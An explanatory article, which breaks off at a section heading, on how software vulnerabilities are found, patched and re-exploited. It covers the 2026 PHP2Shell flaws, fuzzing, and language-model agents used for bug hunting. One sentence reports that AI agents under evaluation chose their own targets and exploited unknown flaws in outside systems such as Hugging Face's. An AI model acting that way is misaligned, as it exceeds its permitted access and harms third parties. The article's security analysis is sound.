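# The Patch Cycle: How Software Vulnerabilities Are Found, Fixed and Exploited Again, and How Jailbreak Patching Compares

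## The life cycle of a vulnerability

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's security rules forbid, such as reading another user's password or running commands on a machine without logging in. Large programs contain many such flaws, and developers fix them piecemeal, mostly after someone reports one. Attackers look for the same flaws and also study the fixes, because many machines keep running the old version for months or years after a new one is released. This cycle has run for decades. Developers of language models now have a similar routine for jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model give help its developer trained or filtered it to refuse.

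Two flaws in PHP, both nicknamed PHP2Shell, went through the whole cycle in the second half of 2026. PHP is a programming language for web servers. WordPress and Drupal run on it, as do 69.7% of websites whose server-side language is known, according to W3Techs figures cited in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*. PHP's developers released fixes for both flaws on 21 October 2026. Either flaw could let a stranger run code on a web server without a password, according to the advisory in the developers' *News Archive* (2026).

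### Terms and parties

An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. When one vulnerability is not enough, an attacker combines several in an exploit chain. A patch is a code change that removes the vulnerability, and developers usually ship it in a new version of the program.

A zero-day is a vulnerability for which nobody has publicly released a patch. The term also refers to an exploit of such a vulnerability. An n-day is a vulnerability that is public and has a patch, but remains on systems that have not installed it. PHP2Shell was a zero-day until 21 October and has been an n-day since, but servers still running the old version remained vulnerable after that date.

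Each disclosed vulnerability gets a CVE record, a public entry with an identifying number. The number is reserved before the entry is published. For example, the number for another PHP flaw was reserved on 28 April 2026 and its entry was published on 10 May, according to the record reproduced by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL, 2026). Between reservation and publication, a number can circulate while the flaw stays secret, which is how the PHP disclosure began to go wrong.

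Coordinated disclosure means reporting a vulnerability privately to whoever can fix it, then publishing it after it is fixed or a deadline passes. Until then, the people who know about it are under an embargo, an agreement not to disclose it before a set time.

The finder is the person or firm that discovers the flaw. The vendor, or the maintainer for open-source software, writes the patch. PHP is maintained by volunteers and supported by a foundation with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026). The operator runs the software and has to install the patch. Most operators get PHP from a Linux distribution or a hosting company rather than directly from the project, so a patch usually passes through another organization before it reaches the server. A broker buys vulnerabilities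 or exploits from finders and resells them to buyers that include governments, usually without telling the vendor. The attacker is whoever exploits the flaw.

### The flaw and its finders

Both PHP flaws involve web requests that fail halfway. In the first, a PHP process runs out of memory while the engine is still filling in a piece of data. The engine jumps to its clean-up code, which treats the half-finished piece as complete. In the second, data from one request outlive the memory that held them, and a later request picks them up. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that independent analysis traces the earliest vulnerable code to PHP 5.4.0, released in 2012, but the PHP project has not stated the full range of affected versions. If the analysis is right, the vulnerable code was publicly readable for about fourteen years.

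A developer under contract to the PHP project had seen signs of the out-of-memory problem earlier, while fixing flaws found in an audit. The PHP Foundation had commissioned the audit in 2024, the first comprehensive outside review of PHP's core in over a decade, and the French firm Quarkslab spent two months on the most exposed components, according to PHP Architect's *PHP Security in 2025* (2025). @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), which follows the project's own post-mortem, gives the fullest account of what happened after the developer noticed the problem. Nobody knew a concrete way to exploit it, so clearer bugs took precedence. Every proposed fix also had a drawback: one would break older programs, another would let attackers take servers down, and a third would force changes to outside extensions. The team wanted consensus and never reached it. The project has since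 called the delay an organisational failure.

It is hard to give a date for when this flaw was "found", because it was known as a bug in 2024, but it only became known that attackers could use it in August 2026, when people had a way to exploit it.

The first was Ryan Austin of Calif, a Californian security firm. On 30 July OpenAI had invited Calif into Patch the Planet, a programme that gives people looking for flaws in open-source software access to OpenAI's models. According to Calif's timeline in OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje que mueve el 70%* (2026), Austin found several attack paths on 1 August with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. He reported the first flaw on 11 August and sent a working demonstration three days later, and PHP's developers confirmed it on 15 August. OpenAI also reported the same root cause on 11 August, independently according to @IT. Wiz,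 a Google-owned security firm, found the problem on 19 August and reported another attack path on 24 August. OpenAI reported one more path on 18 September.

Three parties thus reported the flaw within thirteen days, and a further report came within six weeks, after no such report since 2012. Rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same vulnerability, matters because that party may be an attacker. These findings were only partly independent. Calif was working inside OpenAI's programme, and Wiz used GPT-5.6 Sol alongside Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so all three parties had connections to the same model or its maker. Because they had similar tools and examined the same famous program in the same month, their findings are weaker evidence of how likely rediscovery is by chance than findings from three unconnected teams would be.

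People disagree about how much of the discovery was the models' work. Wiz claims that one researcher did in a week what would have taken a large team months, but Wiz's owner sells one of those models. Daniel Card, a security consultant interviewed in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, gives the human more of the credit because a person decided where to look, starting from a similar bug from 2004.

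### Repair and release

A finder can report a flaw, sell it to a broker, use it or sit on it. All three finders reported this one, and from 11 August the PHP project put the repair ahead of everything else. It still took just over ten weeks, because the objections of 2024 about compatibility, speed and outside extensions had not gone away. The project then sent the patches to Linux distributions and long-term-support vendors under embargo, so that packages would be ready for everyone at the same hour. It had planned the release for 14:00 UTC on 22 October. (Some press reports give the 21st as the original date; Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), which summarises the PHP Foundation's statement, has the 22nd.)

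The embargo broke in its final stage. Most of the times below come from *PHP2Shell*, in which the web-security company Fastly compares the PHP Foundation's timeline with its own traffic records.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers circulate on forums and social media, with a wrong severity score and no technical detail |
| 19:30 | The PHP project announces the release and moves it forward by a day |
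| about 20:00 | Calif mistakenly publishes a video of its exploit at work, then deletes it; copies spread |
| 21 October, about 02:00 | Decoy servers at Amazon record the first of several exploit attempts that night |
| 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool with the flaw's nickname in its name |
| 07:41 | The supplier Chainguard publishes ready-built software images that contain the fix |
| 14:00 | The PHP project releases the patched versions |

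One of the people who posted the numbers was a self-employed consultant with no link to the firms involved. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that he later apologised and explained that his contact had told him there was no embargo. Chainguard's early release of the fix angered the PHP Foundation more, because anyone could now reverse-engineer the fix to find the flaw while most operators had nothing to install. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that he had first consulted several other researchers and had released the fix to the public as well as to customers. Fastly and Amazon had both recorded the scanning hours before the release, so the release did not cause it.

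None of these leaks explains the earliest attempt on record. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes Amazon's report: "Amazon Threat Intelligence identified a PHP2Shell exploitation attempt dating to Oct. 17, 2026." The attempt hit MadPot, a network of decoy systems that Amazon uses to lure attackers and study their methods. Amazon suspects an attacker rather than a researcher because the attempt came from an address on a commercial anonymisation network. Amazon's analysts noticed it only on 21 October, when they reviewed old logs, according to Mynet's *Dünyayı alarma geçirmişti! 'PHP' krizinde çarpıcı detay*.

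Someone outside the group of defenders probably had at least part of a zero-day exploit four days before the patch. Amazon does not know how they got it. The information may have leaked from one of the many firms under embargo, or another party may have found the flaw independently. Amazon also could not tell whether the attempts before the release would have worked on a real server.

### Installation, and attacks on what remains

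The PHP project's notice of 20 October gave operators eighteen and a half hours to prepare. It did not identify the flaws or the affected versions, so administrators had to assume that every installation was vulnerable, as Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) advised. French public administrations, the University of Vienna and London's Metropolitan Police took websites down rather than wait, and Australia's signals intelligence agency took down the site that carried its security guidance.

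Attack traffic grew at once. Matthew Prince, head of the network company Cloudflare, reported thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and eventually millions. Such counts overstate the danger. Fastly stored roughly 250,000 requests from tools whose names included the flaw's nickname. Their senders labelled about a third of these as defensive checks, and many of the rest could not have worked. ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update* noted that the security firm Sophos reported a successful break-in but withdrew the report on 22 October, after a closer look showed only scanning and failed attempts.

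The first confirmed successful attack came some days after the release, on decoy servers set up by Adel Karimi of Perplexity. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that a second researcher, Marcus Hutchins, checked the finding. The US agency CISA then added both flaws to its KEV catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, cautioned in Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* that the decoys had offered attackers favourable conditions and that real break-ins tend to be discovered weeks or months after they happen.

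Check Point, which makes network security equipment, said attacks on its gateways began on 30 October. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the attackers installed backdoors and, in some cases, destructive tools. Other attackers targeted Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. These devices contain PHP, but their owners may not think of them as PHP servers. Even so, three weeks after the patch, Card knew of only a handful of confirmed break-ins and no sign of mass exploitation.

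Attackers will have vulnerable servers to target for a long time. More than half of the exposed servers remained unpatched in mid-November, according to the Censys data in Cybernews' *PHP won't let admins catch a break* (2026). Censys puts the total at over 50 million, while VirusTotal counted just over five million internet addresses running PHP, so the absolute number is uncertain. Customers of shared hosting had to wait for their provider to patch. Others run versions that the PHP project no longer supports, which make up 73% of all installations according to Tom's Hardware. The project published patches for versions 7.4 to 8.1 only as source code, for people able to build PHP themselves, and published none for older versions.

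The patch also left open a related flaw, which PHP's developers disclosed on 23 October. The flaw can be exploited only in an unusual configuration, and the developers advised operators to keep one feature switched off until the next regular release. That release came on 19 November and fixed 18 vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. The security firm Depthfirst had found one of the critical vulnerabilities using AI models. Operators who had not yet installed the October patch were now missing two sets of fixes.

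### Two meanings of equilibrium

If neither attackers nor defenders are winning, the cycle may have settled into what can be called a patch-cycle equilibrium. In this equilibrium, developers introduce flaws about as fast as anyone removes them, and exploitation continues at a cost that neither side changes much. The definition requires both conditions, but one can hold without the other.

The first is about numbers, and it holds if the stock of flaws in the code stays roughly level, with new ones replacing those that patches remove. The number of patches isn't enough to tell whether this is happening. PHP's developers fixed twenty flaws in about four weeks from 21 October, and at least some of that code was very old. Finders may at last be using up a stock of flaws that built up over many years, or they may have found only a small part of a very large one.

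The second claim is about how much skill, time and money an attacker needs to break into a given target. This can rise while the number of flaws stays the same. Modern systems load programs at random places in memory, so an attacker who wants to run code through PHP2Shell must first learn where things are. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar that this was partly why so few attacks had succeeded, and that most of the exploits in circulation did not work reliably on real systems. The skill, time and money needed can also fall while developers are removing flaws faster than they add them, if better tools make each remaining flaw easier to exploit.

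Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?* is an early measurement of the second kind. The security firm gave five language models a working PHP2Shell exploit and asked them to adapt it to an isolated copy of a realistic website. Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 3 hours 28 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6 hours 10 minutes. Of the three models with openly available weights, GLM 5.3 could run code locally but had not broken into the remote target after more than 20 hours, and the other two never completed the first step. Hacktron attributes the absence of mass attacks partly to the need to adapt the exploit to each target and partly to the limits that developers put on access to the strongest models. The test covers only one exploit and one target, and the times exclude finding the flaw because the models started with a working exploit.

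## Continuous fuzzing before language models

Researchers found the PHP2Shell flaws with the help of language models. For about a decade before that, the main automatic way to find vulnerabilities was fuzzing, which means running a program on many generated inputs and watching for failures. Early fuzzers produced purely random input, which most programs reject at the first check. Modern fuzzers get further because they measure which parts of the program each input reaches.

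### How a coverage-guided fuzzer works

Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out the usual algorithm:

1. Start a pool with a few ordinary inputs, called seeds, and record which code they exercise.
2. Pick an input from the pool and change it at random, for instance by flipping a bit.
3. Run the program on the changed input and record the code it reaches.
4. If the program fails, report the failure and save the input that caused it.
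5. If the program doesn't fail but reaches code that no earlier input reached, add the input to the pool.
6. Go back to step 2 until time runs out.

Step 5 makes the difference. Suppose a parser accepts only files that start with the letters FUZZ. It checks the four bytes one at a time, rejects the file at the first mismatch, and has a bug in code that runs only after all four checks pass. A fuzzer that tries four random bytes at a time reaches that code on average once in 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) attempts, which takes 50 days at 1,000 runs a second.

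A coverage-guided fuzzer might start from AAAA and change one byte at a time. One change in 1,024 puts an F first (one in four for the position, one in 256 for the value). FAAA passes the first check and reaches new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and needs to find only the U next. Each stage is slower than the last because the fuzzer also keeps picking older inputs, but finding all four letters still takes an average of only 1,024 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 10,240 runs, or about ten seconds.

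This works because the parser checks the bytes separately. If it compared all four at once, a partial match would reach no new code and the fuzzer would again need 4.3 billion attempts. Some newer fuzzers get around this by recording the values that the program compares.

Suppose the parser then reads a length from the file and copies that many bytes into a space that holds 16. A length of 17 overwrites one byte of adjacent memory, and the program may keep running with no visible sign of a problem. To catch such errors, developers compile the program with sanitizers, which insert extra checks (Böhme and Cadar, *Fuzzing*, 2020). AddressSanitizer stops the program when it accesses memory that it should not. Other sanitizers detect the use of uninitialised memory, or threads that interfere with each other's data.

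### Fuzzing as a service

AFL and libFuzzer are widely used coverage-guided fuzzers. AFL can run a whole program from the command line. libFuzzer calls a single function, so someone first has to write a harness (also called a fuzz target), a short piece of code that passes the generated bytes to the code being tested.

Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to run such fuzzers on open-source projects continuously and at no charge. Each project's developers supply the harnesses. OSS-Fuzz keeps building the software as it changes and passes it to Google's ClusterFuzz system, which fuzzes it on many machines. When the program fails, ClusterFuzz checks whether the bug is new, shrinks the input that triggered it, and works out which code changes could have introduced it. Only the project's members can read the bug report at first. It becomes public after 90 days, or 30 days after a fix if that comes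 sooner. Google also pays people to connect projects to the service, initially $1,000 to $20,000 per project, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Shells Out $600,000 for OSS-Fuzz Project Integrations*.

Five months after the launch, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service covered 47 projects, ran 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs, 264 of them potential vulnerabilities. By August 2023 it had helped to find and fix over 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs, according to a copy of the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. The project's own page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz*, gives over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs as of May 2025. These rounded totals imply roughly 125 vulnerabilities a month up to August 2023 and 140 a month afterwards. The discovery rate did not visibly fall, but the service was also searching more code. Google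 kept adding projects, and in August 2023 it began using language models to widen the coverage, as The Hacker News (2024) reports.

Operating-system kernels need a different kind of input, because programs communicate with a kernel through system calls, such as requests to open a file. Google's syzkaller generates sequences of these calls and runs them inside virtual machines. *SyzParam* (2025) explains that syzkaller builds the sequences from written descriptions of what each call accepts and returns, so a call that needs an open file comes after one that opens it. When the kernel fails, syzkaller tries to write a small program that repeats the failure. *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair* (2025) notes that these programs are less reliable when the bug depends on the timing of two simultaneous operations.

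A companion system, syzbot, runs syzkaller continuously on the main versions of Linux, emails its findings to the kernel's mailing lists and tracks them on a public dashboard. Developers had fixed over 7,000 of these bugs by the time of *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026).

Ding and Le Goues studied 23,907 OSS-Fuzz bugs from 316 projects, reported between May 2016 and October 2020. The fuzzers found half of the bugs within about five days of the code change that introduced them, and developers fixed most of them. This is good evidence that OSS-Fuzz quickly catches new mistakes in code it already tests. But the five-day median covers only bugs the fuzzers found, so it doesn't show how many older flaws they never reach.

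Most of the bugs were not serious security problems. About 52% mainly allowed someone to crash or stall a program, 14% could expose the contents of memory, and 2% were buffer overflow writes, which can let an attacker run code. Ding and Le Goues could match only 98 of the bugs to a CVE record, so CVE counts leave out most of what fuzzers find. Many projects also had long quiet periods between bursts of discoveries, so a quiet period is weak evidence that a program is running out of bugs.

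Sources differ on how trustworthy fuzzer reports are. Kilian and Ingram (2026), both Google employees, claim in *From Finding to Fixing* that OSS-Fuzz has a near-zero rate of false positives. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) write in *SoK* that many candidates from fuzzers and other automated tools are false. The two papers may differ partly because they count different things as false. A fuzzer supplies an input that made the program fail, so the failure is rarely in doubt, but someone still has to decide whether it matters for security. Some failures are also hard to repeat, and Ding and Le Goues classed 13% of the bugs in their sample as unreliable to reproduce.

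### The rising cost of the next bug

When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, its owner can add machines. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) ran AFL and libFuzzer on almost 300 open-source programs to work out how much this helps.

Their model starts with the probability pᵢ that a random input triggers bug i. After n inputs, the expected number of different bugs found is

S(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

The term (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ is the chance that all n inputs miss bug i. With k machines, the fuzzer runs k times as many inputs in the same period, so the expected number of bugs found becomes S(kn). It also runs the original n inputs in 1/k of the time, so it finds the same bugs k times faster. Finding new bugs takes many more inputs, because the easy ones have already been found and the rest have a smaller pᵢ.

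Suppose one bug in a program turns up once in a million inputs, the next once in ten million, the next once in a hundred million, and so on. A machine that runs 1,000 inputs a second gets through 86.4 million a day, and the formula gives these results:

| Machines | Expected bugs found in a day | Time to find as many as one machine finds in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 24 hours |
| 10 | 3.7 | 2.4 hours |
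| 100 | 4.7 | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 | 5.7 | 86 seconds |

In the example, each further bug takes ten times as many machines because it is a tenth as likely as the one before. If it were half as likely, it would take twice as many.

Böhme and Falk found this pattern in a set of 25 programs that each contained a known vulnerability. Every doubling of the machines added about the same number of vulnerabilities, and a straight line explained over 97% of the variation. They also report that 512 machines would cut the time to find the same vulnerabilities from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. They calculated this by dividing the times from ordinary campaigns by 512, rather than by running 512 machines, so the speed-up follows directly from the method. The growing number of machines needed for each new vulnerability is an empirical finding, because it depends on how discoveries became less frequent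 during the recorded campaigns. Real machines would be somewhat slower, since they need time to share what they find.

The rule requires the probabilities to be very uneven, with a few common bugs and a long tail of rare ones. It fails if all bugs are equally likely or only one is left. It also describes what happens when the same fuzzer is given more computing power. Cornelius Aschermann, one of the practitioners quoted in the paper, objected that the difficulty of finding a bug is not fixed, because better ways of generating inputs can reduce the effort by orders of magnitude. In the toy parser above, coverage feedback cut the search from 50 days to ten seconds on one machine.

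### Estimating what a fuzzer has not found

Nobody knows pᵢ for a bug that nobody has found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species their traps have missed, and fuzzing researchers have borrowed their statistical methods. They treat each program branch or bug as a species and each input as one animal caught.

The Good–Turing estimator, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the chance that the next input reveals a new species at about f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of species seen exactly once in n inputs. If pᵢ is the probability that an input belongs to species i, the expected value of f₁ is Σ n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The true chance that the next input reveals a new species is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which is almost the same when the unseen species are rare.

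Suppose a fuzzer has run 86.4 million inputs in a day, at 1,000 a second, and 12 branches have each been reached by exactly one input. The estimated chance that the next input reaches a new branch is 12 in 86.4 million, or one in 7.2 million. That is about one new branch every two hours, so the fuzzer is worth leaving on. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao, f₁²/(2f₂), estimates a lower bound on the number of unseen species, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice. If eight branches have been reached exactly twice, the formula gives 144/16, or an estimated minimum of nine branches still unreached.

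These estimates work better for branches than for bugs. If a fuzzer has found no bugs, f₁ is zero, so the estimated chance that the next input will find one is also zero, which few people would trust. Counting branches instead misses bugs in code that the fuzzer has already reached. The Good–Turing estimator also assumes that the odds stay the same from one input to the next, but a coverage-guided fuzzer changes them whenever it adds an input to its pool. The result applies only to the fuzzer and harness used, and another harness may reach code that the first could not.

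### The Cyber Grand Challenge

People originally had to fix the bugs that OSS-Fuzz found. In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, the first contest in which machines had to find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. Seven systems received unfamiliar compiled programs without the source code. They had to find flaws, prove them with working attacks and repair their own copies. Systems lost points if their patches broke or slowed a program, so switching off the vulnerable feature was not a winning strategy. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million prize.

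Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats the input as unknowns and uses an equation solver to find which values make the program follow a given path. A solver can pass a four-byte comparison in one step, where a fuzzer might need billions of attempts. But the number of paths grows very quickly with program size, so the two methods complement each other.

The contest was easier than working on real software in some ways. DARPA commissioned the programs for the event, and they ran on a stripped-down operating system with only seven system calls. Mayhem then competed against human teams at the DEF CON hacker conference and came last. Lbath and colleagues note that outside such contests, human experts still had to sort the reports, prove the flaws and repair them.

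### What fuzzing misses

A fuzzer tests only the code that its harness reaches. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* reports that OSS-Fuzz reached about 19% of the code in the media library GStreamer, compared with 93% in the compression library bzip2. After GStreamer had been fuzzed for seven years, a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it. Some projects in OSS-Fuzz do not build correctly, so the service does not test them, though their developers may assume that it does. Linux has the same problem. Vyukov (2018) told kernel developers in *syzbot dashboard* that when syzkaller finds no bugs in a part of the kernel, the most likely reason is that it is not testing that part.

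A fuzzer can miss a bug even in code it reaches if the bug needs one particular value. In an example from GitHub, a web server divides by zero if one field of a request is exactly 4,312. The fuzzer ran the function 1,910 times without trying that number, though the coverage report showed the line as tested. Other bugs need more data or time than fuzzers allow. AFL limits inputs to about 1 MB, but one flaw in the library libxml2 needs more than 2 GB. Fuzzers also tend to stop each run in well under a second, so they miss bugs that take several seconds to appear.

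Logic and authorization errors are harder still to find, because they don't make the program crash. A web shop that shows one customer another customer's invoice returns a normal page, and sanitizers don't check who is allowed to see it. Developers can add their own checks, and Google has extended OSS-Fuzz to some flaws beyond memory errors, but someone first has to write down the rule the program should follow.

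Memory errors can also depend on a sequence of events. The second PHP2Shell flaw requires one request to leave data behind and a later request to use that data. A harness that resets PHP after every request would never trigger the flaw.

### Attackers with the same tools

Attackers can also use AFL, libFuzzer and syzkaller. Defenders gain more from these tools in code they fuzz continuously, because they can remove the easy bugs first and leave attackers with the ones that are harder to find.

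Böhme and Falk illustrate this with an imaginary case. Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five more critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker running the same fuzzer would then need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. Böhme and Falk put the chance that an attacker with 5 million machines finds even one at 15% or less. That seems too low under their own rule, because five bugs per hundredfold increase, which is about 6.6 doublings, works out to about 0.75 expected bugs per doubling. Even so, an attacker with twice as many machines as Google would expect to find less than one bug.

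This advantage disappears if the attacker uses a different harness. Anyone can look up how much of a project's code OSS-Fuzz covers, and an attacker can write a harness for the rest, where easy bugs may remain.

Attackers can also read some of the fuzzers' reports. OSS-Fuzz keeps its reports private at first, but syzbot sends many of its findings straight to public mailing lists, often with a program that triggers the bug. An attacker who reads the lists can therefore start work at the same time as the maintainers. In *Auto-invalidating old syzbot reports?*, Biggers (2022) writes that Linux had 888 open syzbot reports in June 2022, 577 of them more than a year old, but that old reports are often for bugs developers have already fixed.

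A crash is more useful to a defender than to an attacker. A developer can often start a repair from the crashing input alone, while an attacker has to turn it into reliable control over the program and often combine it with other flaws to get past further defences. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argue that this difference helps explain why high-end vulnerability research stayed expensive even after fuzzing made some kinds of bugs cheap to find.

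## Vulnerability discovery by language models and the rise in reports

A fuzzer finds a flaw only if the program visibly fails, but a language model can also read the source code and point out a missing check. Developers give the model tools for opening files, compiling code and running programs, and let it choose which to use next. The model and its tools together form an agent, and the software that connects them is the scaffold.

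### How an agent searches code

Designs vary, but most follow roughly the stages that Pesoli and colleagues describe. For a program that reads image files, they might go like this:

1. The agent lists the source files and picks those that handle data from strangers, such as the image parser.
2. It reads the parser and forms a hypothesis, for instance that nothing compares a length given in the file with the space available in memory.
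3. It traces where the length comes from, compiles the program, often with the same sanitizers that fuzzers use, and runs small tests.
4. It tries to build a proof, such as an image that makes the program write outside its memory. If it fails, it drops the hypothesis or marks it as unproven.
5. It compares the finding with those of other agents working in parallel and removes duplicates.
6. It writes a report, sometimes with a suggested patch.

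Reading code helps most with flaws that depend on a rare value or never cause a crash. In GitHub's example of a web server that divides by zero on one particular number, a model may be able to work out that number from the code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) adds that models can infer what a developer intended and spot code that contradicts it, though they still struggle with complicated authorization rules in business software.

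The drawback is that a model starts with a suspicion, while a fuzzer starts with an input that made the program fail. Google's security subsidiary Mandiant runs chains of agents that produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*. During an investigation into stolen source code, they produced over 100 verified, high-severity flaws in two days. Someone or something has to do the verifying, and Pesoli and colleagues include this in the cost of a finding:

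cost per real finding = (C_G + C_V) / (N × π)

C_G is the cost of generating N candidates, C_V is the cost of checking them, and π is the share that are real vulnerabilities. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs and each produces one candidate. Each run reads two million tokens (word fragments) and writes 100,000, which costs $12.50 at the prices Pesoli and colleagues list for the model Claude Opus 4.6, so C_G is $12,500. If a person paid $100 an hour spends half an hour checking each candidate, C_V is $50,000. The total cost per real vulnerability is then $64 if 97% of the candidates are real and $1,250 if 5% are.

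According to Lbath and colleagues, about 5% of the reports that the data-transfer tool curl received in 2025 were confirmed, compared with 97% at wolfSSL, an encryption library. Better proofs in step 4 save money by removing false candidates and shortening the human check on the rest.

### From Big Sleep to Firefox

TechRadar's *Google's AI-powered bug hunting tool* reports that Google used language models in 2024 to write and improve harnesses for OSS-Fuzz, and that the fuzzers then found 26 new flaws, including one in the encryption library OpenSSL. In the same year, Google's Big Sleep agent reported zero-days in real software. In 2025 it found a memory error in the database SQLite that years of fuzzing and manual inspection had missed, according to Techzine.

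DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which followed its 2016 contest for automatic systems, also took place in 2025. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in real open-source projects, whereas the 2016 contest used programs commissioned for the event. Lbath and colleagues still treat the results as benchmark evidence, because planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

They give more weight to results from agents that reported flaws to outsiders. By June 2025, companies on the bug-reporting platform HackerOne had judged 72% of 886 closed reports from an agent run by the firm XBOW to be genuine. In August, a system for Android apps confirmed 97% of the zero-days it reported. Neither agent needed human help during the search, though XBOW's staff reviewed its reports before sending them.

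The best-known results come from the browser Firefox, and Pesoli and colleagues collect them from announcements by its developer, Mozilla, and by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that it offered only to selected partners. Mozilla later reported that Mythos had identified 271 bugs for Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs from all sources in April.

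The jump from 22 to 271 doesn't measure the difference between the models. Mozilla ran Mythos in a scaffold built on its existing fuzzing infrastructure and ran many searches in parallel. The two efforts may also have differed greatly in length and computing power. The share rated high barely changed, from 64% to 66%, so the second effort found many more bugs of about the same severity.

Anthropic has an obvious interest in such figures, but Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms assessed 1,752 Mythos findings and confirmed 90.6% of them. Epoch AI's *Data on Cyber Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had claimed more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity bugs by 22 May, far more than the firms assessed.

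In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating chose their own targets and found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face and the evaluation organisation METR confirmed this.

### A criminal zero-day

Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that it had found a zero-day exploit it believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such case it had identified. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source, web-based system administration tool. An attacker still needed a valid username and password. The tool's developer had written an exception to the authentication rule into the code, a kind of logic error that fuzzers tend to miss.

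Google inferred that AI was used because the script contained tutorial-like explanations, textbook formatting and an invented severity score. These traces are good evidence that a model wrote the script, but much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google wrote in its report that it was highly confident a model had supported both steps, but CyberScoop reports that Google had yet to determine whether AI had discovered the vulnerability. Google was confident that the model was neither Mythos nor its own Gemini.

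The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale. Google thinks its discovery may have stopped them, and SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes in implementing the exploit probably hindered them too. The vendor has since patched the flaw. John Hultquist, chief analyst of the Google group, told Axios (*AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns*, 2026) that there are probably many more such cases that nobody can trace. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since a more careful criminal would delete the tell-tale comments.

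### How quickly open-weight models followed

Anthropic can decide who uses Mythos. Nobody can do the same for an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Lbath and colleagues estimate the delay before such models match restricted or commercial ones, and the answer depends on the measure:

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| First documented discovery in real software without human intervention, with most reports correct | 9.9 months |
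| The same, with about nine in ten reports correct | 13.7 months |
| Best scores on twelve security benchmarks | 7.6 months (95% interval 5.4 to 10.0) |
| Release of GLM 5.3 after Mythos Preview, with similar results on one exploit benchmark | 4 months |

The first delay runs from XBOW's result to April 2026, when Chrome's developers confirmed vulnerabilities reported by an agent that used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. Excluding XBOW's result shortens this delay to about eight months. The second delay ends in October 2026, when 94.5% of the reports from an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true. Both delays are upper limits, because a capability counts only after someone has tried it on real software and published the result.

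These dates also rest on judgement. Lbath and colleagues had Claude agents read and score the evidence. When two of the authors scored the 16 most recent entries themselves, they agreed with the agents' autonomy ratings on only ten. They then clarified the rules, had everything scored again and reviewed each dated step by hand.

The four-month figure comes from Anthropic's test of a different skill, writing exploits for known flaws in browser engines. GLM 5.3 succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But in Hacktron's PHP2Shell test, the newer Mythos 5.1 broke into the website and GLM 5.3 did not. An open-weight model can therefore match last spring's restricted model on a benchmark and still be well behind the current one on a practical task.

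### The rise in CVE records

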